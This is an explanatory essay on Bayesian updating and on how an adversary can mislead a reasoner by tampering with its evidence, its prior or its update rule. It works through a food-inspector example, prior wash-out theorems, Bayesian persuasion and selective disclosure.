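# Manipulating a reasoner's evidence and manipulating its reasoning

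## The ideal reasoner: prior, evidence and update rule

An adversary who wants a reasoner to hold a false belief can tamper with what the reasoner observes, or with the reasoner itself, by altering its starting probabilities or how it revises them. Distinguishing the two requires an account of how a reasoner gets from observations to beliefs. The standard account comes from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how degrees of belief should fit together and change with evidence. A reasoner, in this sense, is anything that holds degrees of belief and revises them when it receives information, such as a person, a committee or a computer program.

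### Degrees of belief and how they change

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept.

Probabilism is a norm for a reasoner's degrees of belief at a single time. If exactly one of a set of possibilities is true, the reasoner's degrees of belief in them should be non-negative and sum to 1. Its degree of belief in any broader claim should be the sum of its degrees of belief in the possibilities where that claim holds.

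The other norm, conditionalization, governs change. Suppose the reasoner learns E and nothing else. It drops every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. For any hypothesis H,

$$P_{new}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}, \quad \text{provided } P(E) > 0.$$

The factor is the same for all possibilities compatible with E because E alone gives no reason to favour one over another. A reasoner who thought one of them twice as probable as another should therefore go on thinking so. However, Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that the probabilities conditional on E should sometimes shift too, when a reasoner who learns that E is true also changes its mind about what makes E true. Conditionalization remains the textbook rule, and the theorems below are about it.

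The reasoner's probabilities before a piece of evidence arrives are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Each posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. The update rule is the function that maps a prior and a piece of evidence to a posterior.

### The inspector and the odds form of Bayes' rule

An inspector has to judge whether a batch of food is contaminated. Before testing, she gives contamination a probability of 0.2. Her test reads positive with probability 0.8 if the batch is contaminated and with probability 0.2 if it is clean. Multiplying out gives her probability for each combination:

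| | Positive reading | Negative reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Clean | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

If the test is positive, she strikes out the negative column and rescales what is left, so the probability of contamination becomes 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. If the test is negative, she strikes out the positive column instead, and the probability becomes 0.04/0.68, or about 0.059.

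There is a quicker way to do this sum, and it will be useful later because it keeps the prior and the evidence in separate factors. Write the prior as odds, the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The inspector starts at odds of 1 to 4. A positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises her odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A negative reading has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so it lowers her odds to 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17, the same 0.059 as before. If she tests twice, and the two readings are independent given the state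 of the batch, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two positives raise her odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A positive and a negative, in either order, cancel and leave her probability at 0.2.

The strength of a test's evidence depends on its false-positive rate as well as its hit rate. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test, again with prior odds of 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients, compared with the inspector's 80%, but also for 30% of healthy ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore only 3, and a positive result raises the probability that the patient is sick to 3/7, or about 0.43. The inspector's test would have raised it to 0.5.

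The method is the same with more than two hypotheses. A murder case in Arbital's *Bayes' rule* (Arbital was an online reference work, mostly on mathematics) has three suspects, Green, White and Mustard, at prior odds of 20 : 2 : 1. The detective then learns that the weapon was a wrench. If guilty, the three would have used a wrench with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, or 2 : 3 : 1 in relative terms, so the posterior odds are 40 : 6 : 1. These relative odds are correct however the detective spreads the remaining 8% of probability over everyone else, and even if none of the three did it.

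Probabilism and conditionalization do not determine which prior a reasoner should start with. A second inspector who starts at 0.02 is also coherent, and the same positive reading, with the same factor of 4, raises her probability only to about 0.075. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, usually by some version of the principle that probability should be spread evenly unless there is a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that principle as a long-standing source of controversy.

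The inspector takes the factor of 4 from her own table. It may match the test's real error rates, but she would update by the same amount if the table were wrong.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before she runs the test, the inspector can ask what she expects to believe afterwards. The answer is what she believes now. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this result the name by which it goes here; probability textbooks treat it as a case of the law of total expectation. The derivation is short. H must be true either together with E or together with its negation, so by additivity

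$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not-}E).$$

Rewriting each term with the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not-}E)\,P(\text{not-}E).$$

So far the argument has used only arithmetic on the prior. The last step uses the update rule. A reasoner that will conditionalize on what it learns will have P(H | E) as its new probability for H if it learns E, and P(H | not-E) if it learns not-E. The left-hand side is therefore its present probability for H, and the right-hand side is the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one is. The same argument works for more than two possible observations, provided that the reasoner is sure to learn exactly one of them.

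For the inspector, the average is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059, which is 0.2 apart from rounding. Her credence has a 32% chance of rising by 0.3 and a 68% chance of falling by about 0.141, and multiplying each change by its probability gives 0.096 in both cases. A small, likely move in one direction balances a large, unlikely move in the other. A reasoner who is nearly certain of a theory should therefore expect mostly to see it confirmed, gaining very little confidence each time, and to lose a lot of confidence on the rare occasion when a prediction fails.

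The theorem rules out counting both a result and its opposite as evidence for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates this mistake with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers argued. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, since witches take care to appear virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, she was guilty, and if she was not afraid, she was guilty and putting on a bold front. An inspector would make the same mistake if she took a positive reading as a sign of contamination and a negative reading as a sign of well-hidden contamination, because if one result raises her probability of contamination, the other has to lower it.

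It is easy to read more into the theorem than it contains. The weights in the average are the reasoner's own, and somebody who knows more will compute a different average. A supplier who knows that the batch is contaminated expects the inspector to end up, on average, at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.059, or 0.412. If the supplier knows that it is clean, the figure is 0.147. Both are compatible with the theorem, because the inspector does not know which kind of batch she has, and her mixture of the two, 0.2 × 0.412 + 0.8 × 0.147, comes back to 0.2. An outsider can thus foresee which way an ideal reasoner's beliefs will tend to move, though the reasoner itself cannot. (Reflection, a neighbouring principle, concerns what a reasoner should believe now on the supposition that its future probability will take some particular value.)

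Updating correctly doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief will be true, or even closer to the truth. One clean batch in five gives a positive reading, and an inspector who tests such a batch moves from 0.2 to 0.5, away from the truth, without making a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz once claimed in a talk that conditionalizing on a true proposition never makes a reasoner's credences less accurate overall. When he tried to prove this, he found that it is false, at least on popular measures of accuracy. Learning a truth typically raises the probability of some falsehoods as well as other truths, and on those measures the losses in accuracy can outweigh the gains.

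### What makes a reasoner ideal

The calculations so far depend on the inspector having made no errors. An ideal reasoner has coherent probabilities, is certain of every logical truth, has the true process among its hypotheses, takes in its evidence correctly and applies its update rule faithfully. A reasoner that fails any of these conditions is imperfect, as every human is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Bayesians defend the ideal as a simple model to understand first and then gradually make more realistic, like the frictionless plane in physics.

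A reasoner is coherent if her degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, as probabilism requires. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30 is incoherent, because the two sum to 1.05 instead of 1. If she bets at matching prices, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

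The rules already given imply logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the possibilities, which is 1. The standard counterexample is Einstein in 1915. He worked out that general relativity entails the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory without making any new observation. An omniscient reasoner would have seen the entailment as soon as it considered the theory, so the derivation could not have changed the reasoner's confidence. One repair is to say that Einstein learned the entailment itself. But then he must have been less than certain of a logical fact beforehand, which probabilism appears to forbid.

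Realizability is the assumption that the reasoner gives a probability above zero to the process that actually produces the evidence. Suppose the inspector's device is stuck on positive, and she gives that possibility zero probability. Each positive reading multiplies her odds of contamination by 4, so after ten readings of a clean batch she puts them at more than 260,000 to 1. Conservation of expected evidence still holds, because before each reading the average of her possible updated probabilities equals her current one. But that average doesn't protect her from error, because it includes a negative result that the device cannot produce. If she had given a stuck device a probability of one in a thousand, then after thirty positives in a row she would have put the probability that it was stuck at about 0.8, and her probability of contamination would be back down near 0.36. But conditionalization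 never raises a probability from zero, so she would need some other way to add a hypothesis that she left out at the start.

A reasoner takes in evidence correctly if it updates on E when, and only when, E happened. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, points out that no real sensor or mind is so reliable. In his example, a person always recognises her friend but sometimes mistakes a stranger for the friend. If a friend and a stranger are equally likely to walk in, and half the strangers fool her, then when she thinks she sees her friend she should be only 2/3 confident that she does. Conditionalizing on "my friend has come in" would make her certain. Sometimes the reasoner knows that it is unsure of its evidence. An inspector who reads the display in bad light, and is 0.9 sure that it says positive, can take a weighted average of her two posteriors, 0.9 × 0.5 +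 0.1 × 0.059, which is about 0.456. This is Jeffrey conditionalization, which generalises the ordinary rule to uncertain evidence.

The remaining condition, faithful execution, is separate because the main arguments for conditionalization support only the claim that a reasoner with a plan for responding to E should plan to conditionalize on E. They don't settle whether it should always follow the plan when E arrives, or whether it will. People forget things, for example, and conditionalization never removes a certainty. Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in the 2023 paper that Schwarz discusses, consider an agent that can hold only the credences 0, 0.5 and 1 in a certain proposition, and they argue that such an agent should not even plan to conditionalize. Schwarz replies that we can ask which of the three is least bad, but all are wrong if the evidence supports 0.8, whereas having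 an imperfect thermometer is no sign of irrationality. An inspector limited to these credences would do well enough after one positive reading, since 0.5 is available to her. After one negative reading she would have to round 0.059, and if she rounded it to 0, no number of later positives could raise it by conditionalization.

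## Three places to intervene: evidence, prior and update rule

What a reasoner believes after an observation depends on its prior p, the evidence e and its update rule u:

$$\text{new belief} = u(p, e).$$

An adversary can change a reasoner's evidence, its prior or its update rule. Evidence manipulation changes, selects or fabricates what the reasoner observes but leaves its prior and update rule alone, so the result is u(p, e′). Prior manipulation changes the prior by some means other than giving the reasoner evidence, and the result is u(p′, e). Rule manipulation changes how the reasoner turns evidence into new probabilities, and the result is u′(p, e). The last two are both internal manipulation because they alter the reasoner itself. A real adversary may do several of these at once.

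### Three routes to the same belief

The inspector with the food test gives contamination a prior of 0.2. A positive reading multiplies her odds by 4, and a negative reading divides them by 4. Suppose the batch is clean and the true reading is negative. Without interference, her probability of contamination would fall to 0.059. Three adversaries each want to make it 0.5 instead. The first makes the display show a positive. The second raises her prior to 0.8 before she looks, perhaps with a drug, without changing her beliefs about how often the test errs. The third inverts her update rule, so that she treats negatives as positives and vice versa.

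The comparison is easier on a logarithmic scale, where readings add instead of multiplying. If we take the base-4 logarithm of her odds, odds of 1 to 4 become −1, even odds become 0, and odds of 4 to 1 become +1. Under the correct rule, a positive reading adds 1 and a negative reading subtracts 1.

| | Prior | Effect of the reading | New log-odds | Expected log-odds after ten more honest readings |
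|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | −1 | −1 | −2 | −8 |
| One swapped reading | −1 | +1 | 0 | −6 |
| Raised prior | +1 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Inverted rule | −1 | +1 | 0 | +6 |

All three adversaries move her to 0, a probability of 0.5. An honest positive would have put her there too, so someone who knew only her final probability could not tell which adversary had interfered, or whether any had.

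The last column shows what happens if she then takes ten more readings of the same clean batch and nobody interferes with the display. A clean batch gives a positive one time in five, so under the correct rule each reading changes her log-odds by 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Ten readings change them by −6, which takes her from even odds to about 4,000 to 1 against contamination. Under the inverted rule, the same readings take her to about 4,000 to 1 in favour of it. These are averages, but ten readings of a clean batch have only about a 3% chance of including five or more positives, which is what it would take to cancel or reverse the shift.

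So honest follow-up evidence makes the damage from one swapped reading or a raised prior matter less, but it makes the damage from an inverted rule worse. After the swap or the raised prior, her log-odds stay two units higher than they would otherwise have been, however many readings she takes. Those two units matter less as her log-odds fall. At −6 her probability of contamination is 1/4097 and at −8 it is 1/65,537, and the difference would change hardly any decision.

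The follow-up readings can't show whether someone swapped the first reading or raised the inspector's prior, because both leave the same offset. To find out, we can check the record, tell the inspector what the first reading really was, and have her redo the sum from the prior she held at the time. She will get −2 if someone swapped the reading, but 0 again if someone raised her prior, because she already had the right reading.

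Not every altered rule leads away from the truth. An inspector who counted each reading double would reach the right answer too confidently, and one who ignored readings would keep her initial belief. But an adversary can cause a lasting error without inverting the rule. Suppose the altered rule makes the inspector count each positive in full but give each negative only a fraction w of its proper weight. On a clean batch, her log-odds change by 0.2 − 0.8w per reading on average. This is an increase whenever w is below a quarter, so she would end up wrong even though she updates in the right direction after each reading.

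### When a changed prior washes out

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two reasoners with different priors who see the same evidence can expect to agree. It helps explain how false priors fade, because the inspector whose prior somebody raised and the same inspector without interference can be treated as two such reasoners. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions, or say that the priors "wash out".

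Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state the theorem for two reasoners with probability functions P and Q. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if everything that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Suppose this holds and both reasoners see the same growing stream of evidence, which in the end settles every question they have probabilities for. Then the largest difference between their posterior probabilities for any one event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 under P. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to a type of Jeffrey conditioning, so it does not depend entirely on the evidence being certain.

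Let P be the untouched inspector and Q the one with the altered prior. The condition then requires that the adversary has not ruled out anything the inspector would otherwise have thought possible. How far the adversary moved her prior matters much less. Nielsen and Stewart point out that priors of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with absolute continuity, whereas priors of 0.000001 and 0 are not, if Q has the zero.

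The inspector's test shows why such a tiny difference matters. Suppose the batch is contaminated and an adversary wants her to think it clean. If he lowers her prior for contamination to one in a million, her log-odds start at about −10. Each honest reading of a contaminated batch adds 0.6 on average, so she needs about seventeen readings to get back to even odds. If he lowers her prior to zero, no number of readings can raise it, and a prior of 1 is just as permanent. Any sufficiently extreme prior can mislead her for an afternoon, but only a prior of exactly 0 or 1 will hold against unlimited readings that she interprets correctly.

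When there are finitely many possibilities, a reasoner can avoid the problem by giving each one a positive probability. She cannot do this for every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as how long a boxing match will last, so some values must get probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality therefore does not require absolute continuity between two people's probabilities, and that absolute continuity assumes a good deal of initial agreement. They also prove a partial converse to the theorem. If P and Q have the same evidence but P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P gives positive probability to permanent disagreement between them.

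"Probability 1" is also a limited guarantee, because the probability is the reasoner's own. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained in 1980 that theorems like this show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will end up certain of the truth, not that they will. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines the cases to which the reasoner gives probability 0. It starts from a theorem by Joseph Doob. If the stream of data could settle whether a hypothesis is true, the reasoner gives probability 1 to its credence converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The exceptions form the failure set, which can include what the paper calls deceptive states, where the reasoner converges to certainty in the falsehood.

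The running example is a coin flipped forever. A reasoner who regards the order of the flips as irrelevant will give probability 1 to the proportion of heads settling to a limit. But in some sequences the proportion never settles, because the runs of heads and tails keep getting longer. A reasoner who observes one of these sequences stays certain that there is a limit, whatever it sees. More generally, if a reasoner gives positive probability to every finite run of data, and probability 1 to a hypothesis that could be false, then every state in which the hypothesis is false is deceptive.

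In a less extreme failure, the reasoner's credence in a hypothesis can swing forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This can happen when the hypothesis is that the proportion of heads stays within some range, and the actual proportion keeps crossing the edge of that range.

The reasoner cannot detect a deceptive state by introspection, since certainty of a falsehood looks to it just like certainty of a truth. Admitting beforehand that deception is possible does not help either. Gong and colleagues discuss reasoners that give the failure set a positive probability, which other philosophers had proposed as a form of modesty. These reasoners do so by giving up the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. When every state is either deceptive or leads to the truth, such a reasoner still becomes certain one way or the other, and then acts on that certainty exactly as an immodest reasoner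 would.

The result makes prior manipulation more serious than the raised prior of 0.8 suggests, because whoever sets a reasoner's prior also decides what goes into its failure set and can put the truth there. A reasoner's confidence that it will avoid deceptive data also doesn't protect it from someone who chooses the data, although evidence manipulation has other limits.

### Changing what the evidence means

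So far the adversary has changed only the inspector's probability that the batch is contaminated. Her prior also includes her table of error rates, and anyone who tampers with that table changes how she interprets every later reading.

Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a coin toss that also applies to a testing device. The device would never err unless someone had wired its output backwards. Two inspectors each give contamination a probability of 0.5 and expect a positive reading with probability 0.5. They differ only in the probability they give to the wiring being correct, which is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. When the device reads positive, the first inspector's probability of contamination rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.1, though both have updated correctly. An adversary could therefore change an inspector's belief about the device without changing her belief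 about the batch, and an untampered reading would then mislead her about the batch.

More readings from the same device would not bring these two back into agreement, because both views of the wiring predict the readings equally well. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, call this an identification problem, meaning that the same long-run frequency of signals can arise in more than one state of the world. Observers learn the frequency but cannot always infer the state from it, so two reasoners can come to agree completely about what they will observe next and still disagree about what it shows.

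If someone swaps the error rates in the inspector's table for her original test, she will expect 20% positives from a contaminated batch and 80% from a clean one. When she then tests a clean batch, she sees about 20% positives and becomes sure that it is contaminated. A colleague with the unaltered table sees the same readings and becomes sure that the batch is clean. Both now predict 20% positives from further tests, so the results will not surprise either of them.

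Acemoglu and colleagues show that a much smaller change than a swapped table can cause the same problem. They start with two observers who are certain how often each signal occurs in each state, then make them very slightly unsure. For every such starting model, there is a way to add this doubt so that the observers' beliefs stay a fixed distance apart in the long run, even as the doubt shrinks towards zero. Each observer is nearly certain that he will learn the truth himself.

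But whether this happens depends on the form of the doubt. In their main example, disagreement persists if the probability of a large error in the assumed frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and vanishes if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. The beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they separate, so early agreement is weak evidence that the observers will keep agreeing.

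Some doubt about what signals mean is still useful, as it was for the inspector whose device might be stuck. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, radioactive residue at a few sites is evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country is evidence of faulty measurements.

All this blurs the line between prior manipulation and rule manipulation. An inspector with a swapped table who conditionalizes correctly has the same beliefs about contamination, after every reading, as an inspector with the right table who applies it backwards. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when such a translation is possible. Economists describe biased reasoners in two ways, either as people who use a non-Bayesian rule or as people who use Bayes' rule with a wrong model of their evidence. The paper proves that a model matching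 a given rule exists exactly when the prior lies strictly between the posteriors that the rule can produce. (That is the condition for a single claim; the general version is geometrical.)

The inverted rule passes the test, since it takes the inspector from 0.2 to 0.5 or to 0.059. The slanted rule, which gives negatives a fifth of their proper weight, also passes, since it takes her to 0.5 or to about 0.16. Someone who followed the slanted rule would update exactly like a Bayesian who believed that the contamination test came out positive for about 30% of contaminated batches and 7% of clean ones. A rule that treats every reading as a positive fails, because it takes her to 0.5 whatever she sees, and a Bayesian would not do that with any table of error rates.

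Even where the translation exists, we can tell the two manipulations apart by asking the inspector what she expects the display to show. Her beliefs about contamination alone would never reveal the difference. Before the first reading, the right table gives a positive a probability of 0.32, and the swapped table gives it 0.68. An adversary who alters only how she responds to readings leaves her prediction at 0.32.

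### Swapping every reading for ever

Evidence manipulation can imitate rule manipulation too. Suppose the adversary crosses two wires so that the display always shows the opposite of the true result. If s is the operation that swaps positive and negative, the inspector arrives at u(p, s(e)). If the adversary had inverted her rule instead, her new rule would be u′(p, e) = u(p, s(e)), which is the same function. After the first reading and ten more, she is at an expected +6 in both cases. The follow-up test worked earlier only because the adversary swapped just one reading.

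A second channel can distinguish the cases. Suppose she takes ten readings of the same clean batch with a second kit that has the same error rates and sound wiring. If the fault is in the first kit's wires, she reads the second kit correctly, and her expected log-odds fall from +6 to 0. If the adversary inverted her update rule for all evidence, she misreads the second kit too, and her expected log-odds rise to +12.

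But the adversary may have inverted her rule for the first kit only. Then she handles the second kit perfectly, and her beliefs match those of the inspector with crossed wires at every step. The two inspectors still need different repairs, because uncrossing the wires would help only the one whose kit is at fault. A colleague who reads the same display would be misled if the kit is at fault, but would get the right answer if the inspector's rule is at fault. So the two manipulations differ in what would happen if somebody changed one of the parts, even when everything that has happened so far is the same.

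The difference matters in practice because the wrong repair can do harm. If an inspector has crossed wires and an inverted rule, the two errors cancel and her beliefs are accurate. A technician who fixed only the wires would make all her beliefs wrong.

### When the clock starts and where the reasoner ends

A harder problem for the definitions is that each posterior becomes the next prior. Suppose the adversary swaps one reading on Monday, and the inspector ends the day with a posterior of 0.5 instead of 0.059. An observer who watches from Monday sees evidence manipulation, but one who starts on Tuesday morning sees sound evidence, a sound update rule and a prior that is too high. The definition of prior manipulation excludes changes made by giving the reasoner evidence, but an observer has to know about Monday's swap to apply that exclusion.

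A lie about the test can even look like a change of rule. Suppose that on Monday somebody tells her, falsely, that the display shows everything backwards, and she believes it completely. As Gong and colleagues note, conditionalization updates a reasoner's conditional probabilities along with the rest. Her new probability of contamination given a negative reading is her old probability given a negative reading and the lie. From Tuesday she treats negatives as signs of contamination, exactly as if someone had inverted her rule, though she has conditionalized faithfully throughout. (The training data of a language model raises the same question of dates, since it is evidence during training and part of the prior afterwards.)

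The classification also depends on where we draw the reasoner's boundary. Suppose the inspector keeps her past readings in a notebook and an adversary alters an entry. If the notebook is outside her, this is evidence manipulation, because she will read a false record. If it counts as part of her memory, the adversary has changed her prior directly. Crossed wires are outside the inspector but inside the laboratory, so if the reasoner is the whole laboratory, crossing them changes its update rule.

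People who discuss adversaries draw the line between manipulating evidence and manipulating reasoning in different places. Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) is about how people cope when others are trying to deceive them. In the comments, he describes a larger agent that can simulate a smaller one and controls some of its input channels. The larger agent wins if it finds inputs that make the smaller one do what the larger one wants, regardless of what arrives through the other channels. A commenter describes the same topic as an adversary who may have compromised some of your internal processes, and treats Habryka's case as the extreme form of this. Under the definitions used here, Habryka's case is purely evidence manipulation, because the larger agent exploits the smaller one's prior and update rule without changing them.

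One could respond that the distinction is a matter of convention, because the same physical act changes its label when the clock or the boundary moves. The algebra seems to support this view, since any change to the evidence on its way in can be written into the rule, and many altered rules can be rewritten as altered tables. If two descriptions give the same beliefs after every possible observation, it's hard to see what fact could make one of them correct.

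But they give the same beliefs only as long as nobody changes anything else. Once an observer has fixed a starting time and a boundary, the prior and rule inside the boundary at the start form a definite state, and a definite series of inputs crosses the boundary afterwards. Whether the adversary changed the inputs or the state is then a question of fact, which the observer can answer using the second kit or the rewired display. Similarly, a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the carriage but not relative to the track, and neither figure is arbitrary once you say which one you mean.

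The reply seems right, but it concedes that the claim that an adversary "only changed the evidence" is incomplete without a date and a boundary. The claim can be true of the inspector on Monday and still give no reassurance to anyone who has to rely on her on Tuesday. An adversary who wants to sound harmless can also choose a date early enough that almost any belief counts as a response to evidence. For someone trying to repair the inspector, a sensible date is the last moment when they have good reason to trust her, and a sensible boundary is one drawn around whatever they can't replace.

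## What an adversary can do with evidence alone

Suppose an adversary can choose what the inspector observes but can't change her prior or her update rule. How far he can shift her beliefs depends largely on what she believes about him. She may know exactly how he chooses her evidence, be unsure whether he interferes, or never have considered that he might.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have a standard example of a reasoner who knows the adversary's policy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially gives guilt a probability of 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor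 chose, and that he chose it to get convictions.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best option is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating report therefore raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

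This scheme gets the prosecutor as many convictions as possible. If an incriminating report left the judge's probability of guilt at 0.6, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent defendants without losing any convictions. A report that clears the defendant makes the judge certain of innocence, because the prosecutor gains nothing by letting a guilty defendant receive one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can produce a distribution of posteriors if and only if it averages to the judge's prior. Suppose her prior probability of guilt is p, and he wants a report that appears with overall probability w and changes that probability to q. He makes the report appear with probability qw/p if the defendant is guilty and (1 − q)w/(1 − p) if the defendant is innocent. With p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and w = 0.6, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7.

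The prosecutor's gain depends on the judge having a threshold for conviction. If his payoff were the probability she assigns to guilt, no investigation would help him, since that probability averages 0.3 whatever he does. But she acquits at 0.3, so he loses nothing when a report lowers the probability to 0, and he gains a conviction when one raises it to 0.5.

The prosecutor also has to know the judge's prior probability of guilt. If he designs the investigation for a prior of 0.35 and hers is really 0.3, an incriminating report raises her probability of guilt only to 0.44, and she acquits everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem with an experienced judge who knows the prior and an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't.

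### How often a belief can reach a given level

The figure of 60% is a case of a general limit, which follows from conservation of expected evidence. Let p be the reasoner's present probability for a claim, and let w be the probability that the adversary's evidence takes her to t or higher. Her possible posteriors average to p. The cases at or above t contribute at least t × w to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So

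$$t\,w \le p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad w \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

For the judge, the bound is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which the prosecutor achieves. An adversary who wants to raise the inspector's probability that the batch is contaminated from 0.2 to 0.5 has at most a 40% chance of success. For a target of 0.99, the limit is about 20%, barely above the prior.

Supplying evidence until her credence reaches t and then stopping doesn't help him. Her credence when he stops still averages to p, so the same argument applies.

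A similar bound covers false beliefs in particular. Whenever the reasoner's probability for a claim is t or more, she gives at most 1 − t to its being false. The probability that she gets to t and the claim is false is therefore at most (1 − t)p/t. Dividing by 1 − p, the prior probability that the claim is false, gives

$$P(\text{reaches } t \mid \text{claim false}) \;\le\; \frac{p/(1-p)}{t/(1-t)},$$

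which is her prior odds divided by the target odds. For innocent defendants the limit is 3/7. To make the inspector 99% sure that a clean batch is contaminated, an adversary would need to overcome a limit of (1/4)/99, or one time in 396.

These limits hold in fact, not just in the reasoner's opinion, because she knows the policy and so has the correct figure for how often an innocent defendant gets an incriminating report. An outsider who knows that the batch is clean can therefore also rely on the limit of one in 396.

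The prosecutor's investigation doesn't change how accurate the judge's verdicts are. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she acquits 40, all correctly, and convicts 60, of whom 30 are guilty, so she is still right about 70. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, and 30 innocent people go to prison.

### Reading a silence

The prosecutor had to report everything he found. Being able to withhold results, but not forge them, doesn't help an adversary in a setting that Kamenica (2019) describes in a review of this literature. The adversary publicly chooses how much he will privately learn, then decides what to reveal in verifiable messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the outcomes are the same as when he commits to a reporting policy in advance.

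Withholding evidence gains little when the audience knows the evidence exists, because the audience can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a supplier has a certificate grading his batch from 1 to 10, which he may show or keep back, and the inspector knows he has it. A supplier with a 10 will show it. Silence therefore means 9 or less, so a supplier with a 9 will also show his certificate, to avoid looking like an 8 or worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only a supplier with a 1 has no reason to show his certificate, and the inspector treats silence as a 1. Economists call this unraveling. If anyone could print a certificate for free, the inspector would learn little from seeing one or from not seeing one.

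Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, lists several ways in which unraveling can fail. Disclosure may be costly, which way the sender wants to push the audience may depend on what he knows, or the audience may not know whether he has any evidence. To illustrate the last case, suppose the supplier has run the inspector's test once with probability q, and would show her a negative result but hide a positive one. If q is 0.1, his silence raises her probability of contamination only from 0.2 to 0.21. If q is 0.9, it rises to 0.42. If she is certain that he ran the test, it rises to 0.5, as if she had seen the positive result herself.

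Rappoport proves that this pattern is general, at least in the equilibrium that is best for the audience. One audience expects more evidence than another if it thinks senders with extra evidence are more common relative to the senders they could imitate by withholding some of it. That audience responds less favourably to every message, whatever its preferences. As a possible example, Rappoport cites research on a "CSI effect", in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict when prosecutors presented the same evidence.

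The same rule applies to filtered evidence, which is true evidence that someone has selected for the conclusion it supports. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* calculates the probability that the coin favours heads under two reporting policies. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the three heads multiply the odds by 8, and the probability is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 0.06.

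The reasoner should therefore update on the speaker's choice to say something, as well as on what he said. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another, revealing no prize. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, she should keep her door.

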